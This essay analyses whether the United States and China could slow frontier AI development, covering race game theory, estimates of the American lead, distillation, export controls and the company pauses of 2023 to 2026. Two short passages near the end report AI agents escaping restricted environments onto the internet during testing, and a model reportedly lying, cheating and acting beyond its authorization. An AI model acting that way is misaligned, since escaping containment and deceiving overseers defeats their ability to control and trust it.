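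Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Infobae reports that this would require the American government to exempt them from antitrust law. Finally, the United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four increasingly ambitious deals with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

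Infobae fairly objects that the one step Anthropic takes alone lets others check its conduct but doesn't slow it down. In the stag hunt, though, rivals need grounds to expect restraint before they will slow down themselves, and a company or country that lets others check its conduct gives them better grounds.

Amodei also limits how far democracies should slow down without China. His essay proposes gaining extra time without giving up the American lead, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would accept a slowdown only if it did not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he suggested that a country two years ahead might use six months of its lead to work on safety.

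The leader can therefore gain no more time alone than the length of its lead. Suppose it is a year ahead and halves its speed while its rival keeps going at the leader's old pace. The rival catches up after two years. The leader has done one year's work in that time, so it has gained one year. Stopping for a year would gain the same. To get the year or two that Amodei wants, the democracies need a lead at least that long, or China has to slow down too.

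The New Indian Express column treats the proposal as a case of Subversion, because it asks the leader to slow, expects the follower to continue, and relies on export controls to hold the follower back. The column argues that in Roussel and colleagues' model, greater fear of disaster makes the follower stop, but having fewer chips does not. This is correct, and a wider gap between the two even makes the follower less willing to pause. But a wider gap also makes the follower's racing matter less. A follower with a 12 percent chance of winning on equal terms would have a 38 percent chance if it raced while the leader paused. If its chance on equal terms fell to under 1 percent, racing against a paused leader would raise it to only about 3 percent.

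Export controls could still make an agreement harder to reach, because they reinforce Chinese suspicion that the proposal is self-serving. In the stag hunt, a country that suspects its rival of using a slowdown to get ahead should race.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a complete pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He proposed legislated speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence and so induces others to race. Rivals may well pay more attention to what Anthropic builds than to Amodei's recommendations.

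### Whether the conditions hold today

Having few players is the condition for restraint that comes closest to being met. Roussel and colleagues defend a two-state model, arguing that computing infrastructure and talent are heavily concentrated. They expect a pause to be harder to sustain with more players, as *Racing to the Precipice* would predict. Two governments could cover most frontier development if they wanted to. But neither government is a single player with steady aims. Roussel and colleagues note that an American administration also wants to win the next election, which can lead it to choose policies that are bad for the country in the long run.

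The prospects for verification are much worse. The New Indian Express compares the problem with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground, because other countries could not detect underground tests from a distance. According to a column in Infobae, Amodei compares his speed limit on self-improvement with the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles and calls it barely possible. The column replies that satellites can count missiles, whereas a data centre training a new model looks from outside like one answering questions about recipes.

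The AI company employees who petitioned the American government in July support pacing, but they acknowledged in their letter that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Embedded evaluators could supply some of those tools within a country. Between countries, each government would have to admit inspectors the other trusts, and Trump has already said that a country in the lead does not open up its AI.

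Judging by the nuclear treaties, governments could begin by limiting what they can observe. For AI, that might mean chips and data centres rather than the speed of self-improvement. Such limits would be weaker than they look, because a company with better methods can get more progress from the same hardware. According to the column, Amodei concedes in his essay that companies might game limits on inputs.

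If governments believed the danger was high, that belief could substitute for verification. At risks of 5 and 9 percent, each country slows without checking on the other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, once the risk is great enough, pacing continues however long the delay.

Roussel and colleagues think this belief is growing. They cite open letters, a YouGov poll in which 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61 percent of Americans saw risks to humanity. They also cite the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and the AI safety institutes that followed. This evidence shows that concern reached governments, but much of it dates from 2023 and 2024 and is weak evidence of what current leaders think. Trump calls the fear of a takeover a hoax. The New Indian Express quotes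 Scott Bessent, his Treasury Secretary, on the prospect of a Chinese lead: "Nothing else would matter." In the model, Bessent's view puts *W* at its maximum, where restraint is hardest.

Each side's expectations of the other also matter. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, American officials may be responding to a race that their own policy could start. But Roussel and colleagues report that Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with over $53 billion in investment. American officials looking for proof of a race can point to this roadmap, although it is a company's plan and not the Chinese government's.

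### Leaders who doubt the danger

All of this has a serious weakness, which is that leaders who think a disaster very unlikely are still in the original dilemma.

A race can start even if only one government is sceptical of the risk. Suppose A's leaders put the risk at 0.5 percent if one country races and 0.7 percent if both do. If B slows, they expect a payoff of 9.5 from racing and 6 from slowing too. If B races, they expect 3.3 from racing and 0.5 from slowing. They therefore race whatever B does. If B's leaders believe the 5 and 7 percent in the first table, they would prefer mutual restraint, but they race because they can see that A will.

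One answer is that even a sceptic who thinks disaster unlikely has reason to slow down if it would be bad enough. If a disaster means losing 1,000 points instead of 100, a country does best to slow down when its rival does, as long as the risk from one country racing alone is above 0.4 percent. This might persuade a leader who thinks the danger is remote, but not one who thinks it is a hoax.

Rendall and colleagues argue that even leaders who dismiss a machine takeover as science fiction have reasons for restraint, because a race could also lead to war. It could encourage governments to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, or make a country fear that its rival will soon be able to destroy its nuclear forces or shoot down its missiles. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat such attacks even if a superintelligence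 planned them, but a mistaken fear could still make a government quick to shoot in a crisis. Leaders who dismiss a takeover generally do believe nuclear war is possible, so a race can have the payoffs of a stag hunt even for them. But they would have to be convinced that racing on AI makes war more likely, which is harder to show than that war would be terrible.

A serious accident might also change leaders' minds, as Hinton expects, and so might a new government's advisers. The risk that leaders perceive could then rise quickly, but verification tools take longer to build, so a government persuaded late may want a deal it has no way to check. Sceptical governments therefore have some reason to develop those tools now, since doing so costs little and doesn't commit them to anything.

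## Whether China would overtake if the United States slowed

Someone who takes the danger of AI seriously may still refuse to slow down if China would then overtake the United States. Many American officials assume it would. Whether they are right depends on how large the American lead is and how much of China's progress comes from following American work.

### How large the lead is

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 on Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI), with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about 152 on the index and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3.2 scored about 145.

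*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index found a gap of only 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models in March 2026. That figure comes from Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503, and the best Chinese model scored 1,464. The percentage means very little because, as with the ECI, only differences between scores are meaningful. Adding 1,000 to every score would cut the gap to 1.6 percent without changing which model anyone prefers. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means users prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. If both models can handle most of the questions users ask, they can nearly tie in the voting and still differ greatly on hard tasks.

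In July 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, topped Arena's coding test, and Axios ran the headline "China just erased America's AI lead". Faster, Please!'s *Down with American data centers! Up with Chinese AI!* put the model at about the level of Claude Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's flagship until the month before, and noted that the best American models were still ahead on many broader measures. Heffernan reports that a joint American and British assessment found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest American models in cyber capabilities.

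Release dates also understate the American lead. Epoch AI dates a model from its public release, but American companies often use their best models internally for months first, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. For this reason, a December 2026 article in the newsletter ChinaTalk adds two months to the lead, making it about nine months.

A gap in months can also be measured in more than one way, as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The first measure is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, and the second is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Suppose the leader gains 12 points a year on some index, and the follower gains 8 and is 6 points behind. The leader was at the follower's level six months ago, but the follower needs nine months to reach the leader's present level.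 Published estimates usually use the first measure. If the leader stopped, the second would be the relevant one, but it is harder to estimate because it requires a forecast.

American officials' estimates vary too. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, put the American lead at "maybe three to six months" in August 2025, according to Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*. He later said six to nine months. Trump says only that America leads by a lot.

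The heads of Chinese laboratories have mostly been pessimistic about overtaking the United States. In January 2026, Justin Lin (also known as Lin Junyang), who later complained about American calls to slow down, put the chance that a Chinese company would surpass OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at under 20 percent. Tang Jie, of Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), warned that the gap might be widening. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful and thought China could realistically catch up in three to five years. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*, which collected these remarks, also reports that Zhipu and another Chinese startup had just raised over a billion dollars on the Hong Kong stock market. Tang therefore had a commercial reason to sound more confident than he did, which makes his warning more credible.

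### How a follower gains from a leader

ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who is drafting, which means riding close behind another cyclist to reduce wind resistance. A company can draft behind a leader in several ways.

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, gets the most attention. It requires less computing than reinforcement learning. If a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts, a developer using reinforcement learning has to run about 1,000 attempts to get one success to learn from, while a model that can already solve such problems can provide a worked solution in a single request. American companies now use more than half their computing resources for techniques related to reinforcement learning, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, so a follower could save a lot of computing. The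 article describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after it trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's own best model. This result shows that distillation works, but not how much Chinese companies have gained from American models.

In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Helen Toner (2026) cited an Anthropic report that three Chinese companies had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. By September, Anthropic was reporting that five companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Both counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses.

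Ideas also spread as researchers change jobs and talk to one another, and knowing that something is possible encourages others to try it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited public information. Several laboratories also built reasoning models soon after OpenAI released the first one.

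A follower can also save money by buying training data and environments later. Frontier companies pay high prices for new datasets and reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks that models practise on. ChinaTalk reports that sellers often offer these to more buyers a few months later, at much lower prices.

Finally, Chinese companies use American chips. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast on AI, says these will provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some legally, including more than a million graphics cards this year that were just under the export limits, and smugglers bring in others. But they mostly rent chips in foreign data centres. In 2025, for example, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers. They brought their training data in suitcases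 full of hard drives, because sending it over the internet could have taken months, and planned to fly home with the finished model.

### The Institute for Progress estimate

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, has estimated how much distillation shortens the American lead over China. As ChinaTalk describes the calculation, the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have risen with compute, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months, based on scarce evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with distilling its R1 model. The remaining lead of about 6.5 months is close to the one that Epoch AI measures.

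Sixteen is four doublings, so on this estimate each doubling of compute is worth 13 / 4 = 3.25 months. Distillation is worth two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours likens it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. If American laboratories have *R* times as much compute as Chinese ones, their lead in months is

lead = 3.25 × log₂(*R*) − 6.5

Halving American compute reduces *R* from 16 to 8. If distillation always closes 6.5 months of the gap, the American lead falls from 6.5 months to 3.25. Distillation might instead close half of whatever gap exists, since a smaller gap leaves less to copy, in which case the lead would fall by less.

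| American compute | Ratio to China's | Lead without distillation | Lead if distillation is worth 6.5 months | Lead if distillation recovers half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 16 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | about 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4 | 6.5 months | none | 3.25 months |

American laboratories could give up half their compute and still lead by three to five months. That cut would shorten their lead only once, but a freeze would eventually shorten it more. If American compute stopped growing while China's doubled every year, the lead would shrink by up to another 3.25 months each year.

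This calculation is rough, partly because sources define the ratio of 16 differently. Heffernan describes it as an advantage in training compute, while ChinaTalk describes it as an advantage in all the compute the laboratories can use. American companies have more customers to serve, so their advantage in training compute may be smaller. If it were 8 to 1, the expected lead would be 9.75 months, leaving only about three months to be explained by distillation.

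Better use of compute might also explain why China is closer to the United States than its compute predicts. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that distillation is oversold. It gives a model a very good start on reasoning, but it is far from the main driver of Chinese progress, and losing access to American models would not substantially slow Chinese laboratories. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese laboratories use compute better, citing an argument by Epoch AI's Anson Ho that laboratories with little compute have no special reason to innovate faster than those with a lot. Laboratories with more compute can run more experiments, and Chinese discoveries also spread to American laboratories.

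ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, provides some evidence against Beren's view. Hindustan Times reported that its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not use distillation to improve its models and acknowledged that this was causing it to fall behind. This is only one company, but Zhang had no obvious reason to exaggerate the harm from his own decision.

Other estimates give IFP's estimate less independent support than they seem to. Hindustan Times quotes Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, as saying that the gap could almost double without distillation. But *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, shows that Khan also wrote about pacing for IFP, so his estimate may not be independent of IFP's.

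### What would happen if the United States slowed

ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down alone and probably keep its lead. The article considers limits on what companies put into AI development and delays in releasing what they have built.

The limits might cap compute or restrict the use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects them to shrink the American lead substantially without eliminating it. One reason is that each step up in capability takes several times more compute, so a large cut in compute sets the United States back less than one might expect. IFP's figures support this for a cap that halves American compute, but not clearly for one that cuts it to a quarter.

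Restricting automated research seems riskier than capping compute. If AI systems can greatly speed up the development of their successors, a country that forbids this could lose its lead much faster than past trends suggest. But researchers at Chinese laboratories told Hindustan Times that such self-improvement may need sophisticated infrastructure that companies reliant on distillation will not have.

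With delayed releases, companies would keep building at full speed but test each model for longer before the public could use it. ChinaTalk points out that this isn't pacing, because capabilities would grow as fast as before. Delaying releases could widen the real gap between American and Chinese capabilities, since Chinese laboratories would have only older models to learn from.

Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in March, and a Chinese company matches it in October. The real lead is nine months, but the public sees a lead of seven. Now suppose the American company delays the release by six months, to September. If Chinese progress depends entirely on released models, the Chinese company matches it the following April, and the real lead grows to 15 months. If Chinese progress doesn't depend on released models at all, the Chinese company still matches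 it in October, so the real lead stays at nine months while the lead the public sees shrinks to one.

Delay has other drawbacks. American companies would earn less from their best models, and that revenue pays for compute. ChinaTalk expects them to lose revenue but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors. Waiting also gives spies more time to steal a model before anyone else can use it.

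If Chinese progress depends on American progress, a slowdown also gains more time than Amodei's rule that the lead limits pacing would suggest. That rule assumes that China keeps its old pace. Under that assumption, a United States that is seven months ahead and halves its speed gains only seven months. But if half of China's speed comes from following the United States, China would slow to three-quarters of its old pace. It would then need 28 months to catch up, and the United States would gain 14 months. The one-half figure is invented, but any dependence on the United States would increase the time gained.

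Hindustan Times makes the same point with a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. The comparison overstates China's dependence on the United States, because Chinese laboratories have their own chips and researchers. They would not stop if American laboratories did, though they would probably slow down. The evidence therefore suggests that if the United States slowed moderately, China would not soon overtake it, but the evidence is much weaker for a slowdown that lasted many years.

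### Why no lead may feel large enough

Officials might not slow down even if they accepted all of this. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the implicit answer is always "the larger, the better", and that the obstacle is therefore more psychological than technical.

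Her explanation is that whenever the frontier gap looks comfortable, people cite some other Chinese advantage. She examines several of these and finds that most would not matter during a slowdown:

- China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity is no substitute for missing chips.
- China trains many AI researchers, and some famous ones have returned from America. But of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much.
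- China is supposed to have more data because of state surveillance, but laboratories in both countries pretrain largely on the same, mostly Western, internet.

People also mention China's strength in selling AI, in open models and in using AI across the economy. Qian is right that none of these would let China overtake at the frontier. But someone who worries mainly about economic or military power could reasonably care more about how widely a country uses AI than about who has the best model, so she has not shown that these worries are irrational.

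Sacks's remarks fit her account well. He later put the American lead at six to nine months, about three months more than his earlier estimate, and still concluded that "every month counts", as 80,000 Hours quotes him. If a larger lead doesn't make officials more willing to slow down, widening it with export controls will not by itself produce a slowdown.

### How rivalry can slow a competitor

Competition can also slow AI progress, because rivals try to hold each other back. American export controls are the main example. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the United States and the Netherlands have kept China from buying them since 2019. Since December 2024, the United States has also banned sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips need. Partly as a result, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according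 to 80,000 Hours.

Large numbers of chips have reached China despite the controls. Heim's April 2025 article *Chinese AI Will Match America's* describes how the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 3 million chip dies for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company. Together they had the computing power of about a million Nvidia H100 chips, far more than smugglers had brought in. Heim still thought that the controls had substantially slowed China. He compared chips to production lines. A company with few lines can still build one flagship product but cannot make it in volume. A chip shortage may therefore have less effect on the best Chinese model's test scores than on how many experiments its developers can run and how many customers they can serve.

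Renting was the largest gap in the controls until November 2026. On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export control agency, released a rule that took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. That is the maximum output of about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The engineers with the suitcases had rented about 300 servers. At the usual eight chips each, that would be around 2,400 chips, more than three times the limit if they were H100s.

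BIS tried to close obvious loopholes in the rule. Operators can't split the work between linked sites, because the limit applies to all of them together. A Chinese company can't avoid the rule by renting through an intermediary. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre that already has the chips may need permission if it starts using them for a Chinese customer. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, with an exemption for companies with American headquarters, which must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Operators that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what social media users see. This exemption may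 be hard to police, because many of the same chips can also train language models.

By IFP's figures, if the controls halved China's compute, the American lead would grow by 3.25 months, enough to cancel the effect of halving American compute. If China lost all its American chips and kept only a third of its compute, the lead would grow by about five months. That is close to an upper limit, because the United States can't take back chips already in China.

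Early reports suggest some effect. Zhipu has postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, according to a Reuters report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article says the gap, previously three to six months, could grow to about nine. But it appeared within days of the new rule, so the nine-month figure is a projection.

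Anthropic and OpenAI are also trying to stop distillation by hiding their models' full reasoning and using automated filters to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers are collecting 90 to 99 percent less data, but it expects them to find ways around the safeguards. Hindustan Times reports that the company might lose 5 to 7 percent of its revenue as a result of these measures. ChinaTalk gives reasons to doubt that the effect will last. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from an answer and a short summary. In programming, customers can still see the code a model writes and the actions it takes, and can test which of them worked.

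Blocking distillation might widen the American lead, but it would also make China's pace less dependent on America's, so a later American slowdown would slow China less. Hindustan Times suggests that American laboratories may come to regret blocking distillation, because they may be better off with Chinese companies distilling their models than finding their own way to the frontier.

Some Chinese executives already want to find an approach of their own. Zhang gave his staff a strategic reason to avoid distillation: copying Claude could at best keep closing the gap but would make it hard "to truly surpass". AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* compares this with the Soviet Union's attempts to copy American chips one for one, which left it permanently behind. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that without more originality "China will forever be a follower".

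### Whether controls push China towards its own chips

Critics of export controls make a similar argument about hardware. If China can't rely on American chips, it has more reason to build its own, and the United States eventually loses customers and leverage. Jensen Huang made this argument while leading Nvidia, which wanted the sales, but people without that interest have also made parts of it. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) says Chinese policymakers have an incentive to push harder for a fully self-reliant chip supply chain.

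When the United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip in January 2026, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it, to protect Chinese chipmakers. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's Ascend chips. Beijing's instruction also counts against Huang's argument, because it suggests that China would pursue self-reliance even if it could buy American chips.

These chips are still far behind Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 35 to 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200, depending on the workload. Matching one Rubin would take roughly 18 to 25 Ascends, and they would use more power. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Our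 latest work*. Memory is also a bottleneck, because Huawei can get Chinese-made memory for only about 16 percent of this year's AI chips.

China can also retaliate. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the week of the Trump-Xi summit in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire that month. The electronics industry uses all three, so a long dispute could slow American hardware production too.

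How much China's self-reliance in chips matters depends on when the United States slows down. Over the next two or three years, Chinese chipmakers probably can't replace what export controls block, so the controls would help the United States keep its lead during a slowdown. The controls would help much less in ten years if China has a complete chip industry of its own by then.

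## What attempts to slow AI development achieved, 2023 to 2026

Competition does not always override restraint. Since 2023, some companies have stopped work while their rivals carried on, though only for days or weeks.

### The 2023 letter and Anthropic's pledge

Signatories of the March 2023 open letter wanted a six-month pause on every system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and a government moratorium if the laboratories refused. No laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one. In May, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company was training a new model called Gemini, and by December Google said it was better than GPT-4 on most tests. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July.

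OpenAI waited before training a successor to GPT-4. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. He said this to correct a claim in a draft of the letter, not to accept its demand for a pause. Outside observers could easily have mistaken the company's own schedule for a pause.

The letter's failure is only weak evidence about the effect of competition, because many of the people who ignored it, including Amodei, saw little point in a pause. A laboratory that expects no benefit from stopping would not stop even if it had no rivals.

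Anthropic's change of policy is better evidence. In September 2023, as the letter's six months ran out, the company published a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the promise. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's decision to pause now depends on what its rivals are doing, which it did not under the old policy. This is the clearest case so far of competition removing a restraint. Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive proposed that the whole industry pace itself.

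However, Anthropic's closest competitors are American, so the change is better evidence about competition between companies than between countries. The American government could have removed much of the pressure by binding Anthropic and these competitors to the same rule.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work after test versions of their models got into other organisations' systems online. The two companies had no agreement with each other to do so.

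On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Six days later, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model yet. On 31 August Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, the next day.

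OpenAI's second pause, which began on about 20 September, was broader. It covered reinforcement learning on the company's frontier models and "internal inference", the company's own use of those models. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that both resumed on 1 October. Stopping internal use may have slowed OpenAI's work more than stopping training, since AI companies increasingly rely on their best models to help develop the next ones.

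Before it resumed frontier training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several ways onto the internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws and cut off the models' internet access. OpenAI itself decided when the fixes were good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review earlier in the year by METR and Redwood Research, another evaluation group, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

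OpenAI's rivals did not join its pause. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to Reuters, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, according to 9to5Google. OpenAI itself launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in the same week that its training was on hold (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat, but Mark Zuckerberg implied in mid-September that the industry did not need to slow down.

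A rival that wanted to join OpenAI's pause would have had little chance to do so. OpenAI made the pause public on about 25 September, less than a week before it ended, and did not announce that it had ended until 23 October. For three weeks, any rival holding back because it believed OpenAI was still doing so would have been alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such a delay in discovering what a rival is doing makes pacing harder to sustain.

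In late September OpenAI also cancelled its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization". Gangwar writes that the company had expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at handling tasks without human help. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. Customers therefore waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for an upgrade, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 Astra would have come out.

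By then the companies were competing as hard as ever. OpenAI advertised the new model as better than Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. Bloomberg reported that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The timing is consistent with competition shortening delays, but OpenAI may have released the model then simply because it was finished.

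### The employees' letter and the White House accord

The employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July 2026 wanted the American government to help develop the means to slow all frontier AI development, which no company could provide alone. Unlike the 2023 signatories, they did not ask companies to stop immediately. The letter imposed no limits, and two months later Trump was promising not to slow AI development.

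On 29 September, three days after that promise, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what the White House called an Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). No Chinese company signed it. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". An auditor might catch a company that breaks its own safety rules, but none of these terms limits how fast a company may develop AI.

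Some members of Congress want binding limits. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, who called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and said this "can't wait until 2027". Such a law would test the competition claim much better than the accord does, because it would bind every American company while Chinese companies could continue.

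### Talks between the United States and China

Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Officials discussed the subject again during trade consultations in September, in what *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) called the countries' first AI dialogue. When the presidents met at the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control and Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, 2026, *‘Under human control’*).

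They nevertheless agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with its next meeting due by November. They also agreed on a channel through which each government could alert the other to serious AI incidents, but the White House did not explain what kind of incident would justify using it (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

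Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the channel could work, both governments would have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be to share. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites in either country without permission. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

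None of this would limit what either country builds, but it could make a later agreement easier, because governments that receive incident reports from their companies will know more about what those companies are doing. On 10 November Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the coming summit in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue, but wanted "no illusions" about the countries' differences. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, was more pessimistic. VOA reports that he thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could produce. At a Council on Foreign Relations panel, he said China is near enough to the United States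 to believe it can catch up.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific leaders' summit. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* quotes Xi calling for the two countries to coordinate so that AI always remains under human control. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology and would not allow it, according to VOA. He also called AI "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements".

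The same day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi both thought it good to have safeguards, at least minimal ones. When they asked what that meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz, *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*). Back in Washington on 20 November, he announced that the two countries would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes this as a new move for him and links it to growing technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. He gave no details of the guardrails and promised in the same briefing to keep pushing for new American data centres.

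Trump can reject international regulation and still accept a deal with Xi without contradicting himself, because a bilateral deal gives no outside body power over American companies. But he ruled out in his speech anything that would "control or stifle" AI, and that includes a limit on the pace of development.

The most specific result of the summit concerned weapons. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not conduct major military actions by itself. He said this had "nothing to do with competition", The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. They may have been able to agree because a country can keep an officer in charge of launching an attack without slowing the development of its models. According to VOA, the understanding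 appears in none of the written statements from the summit, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

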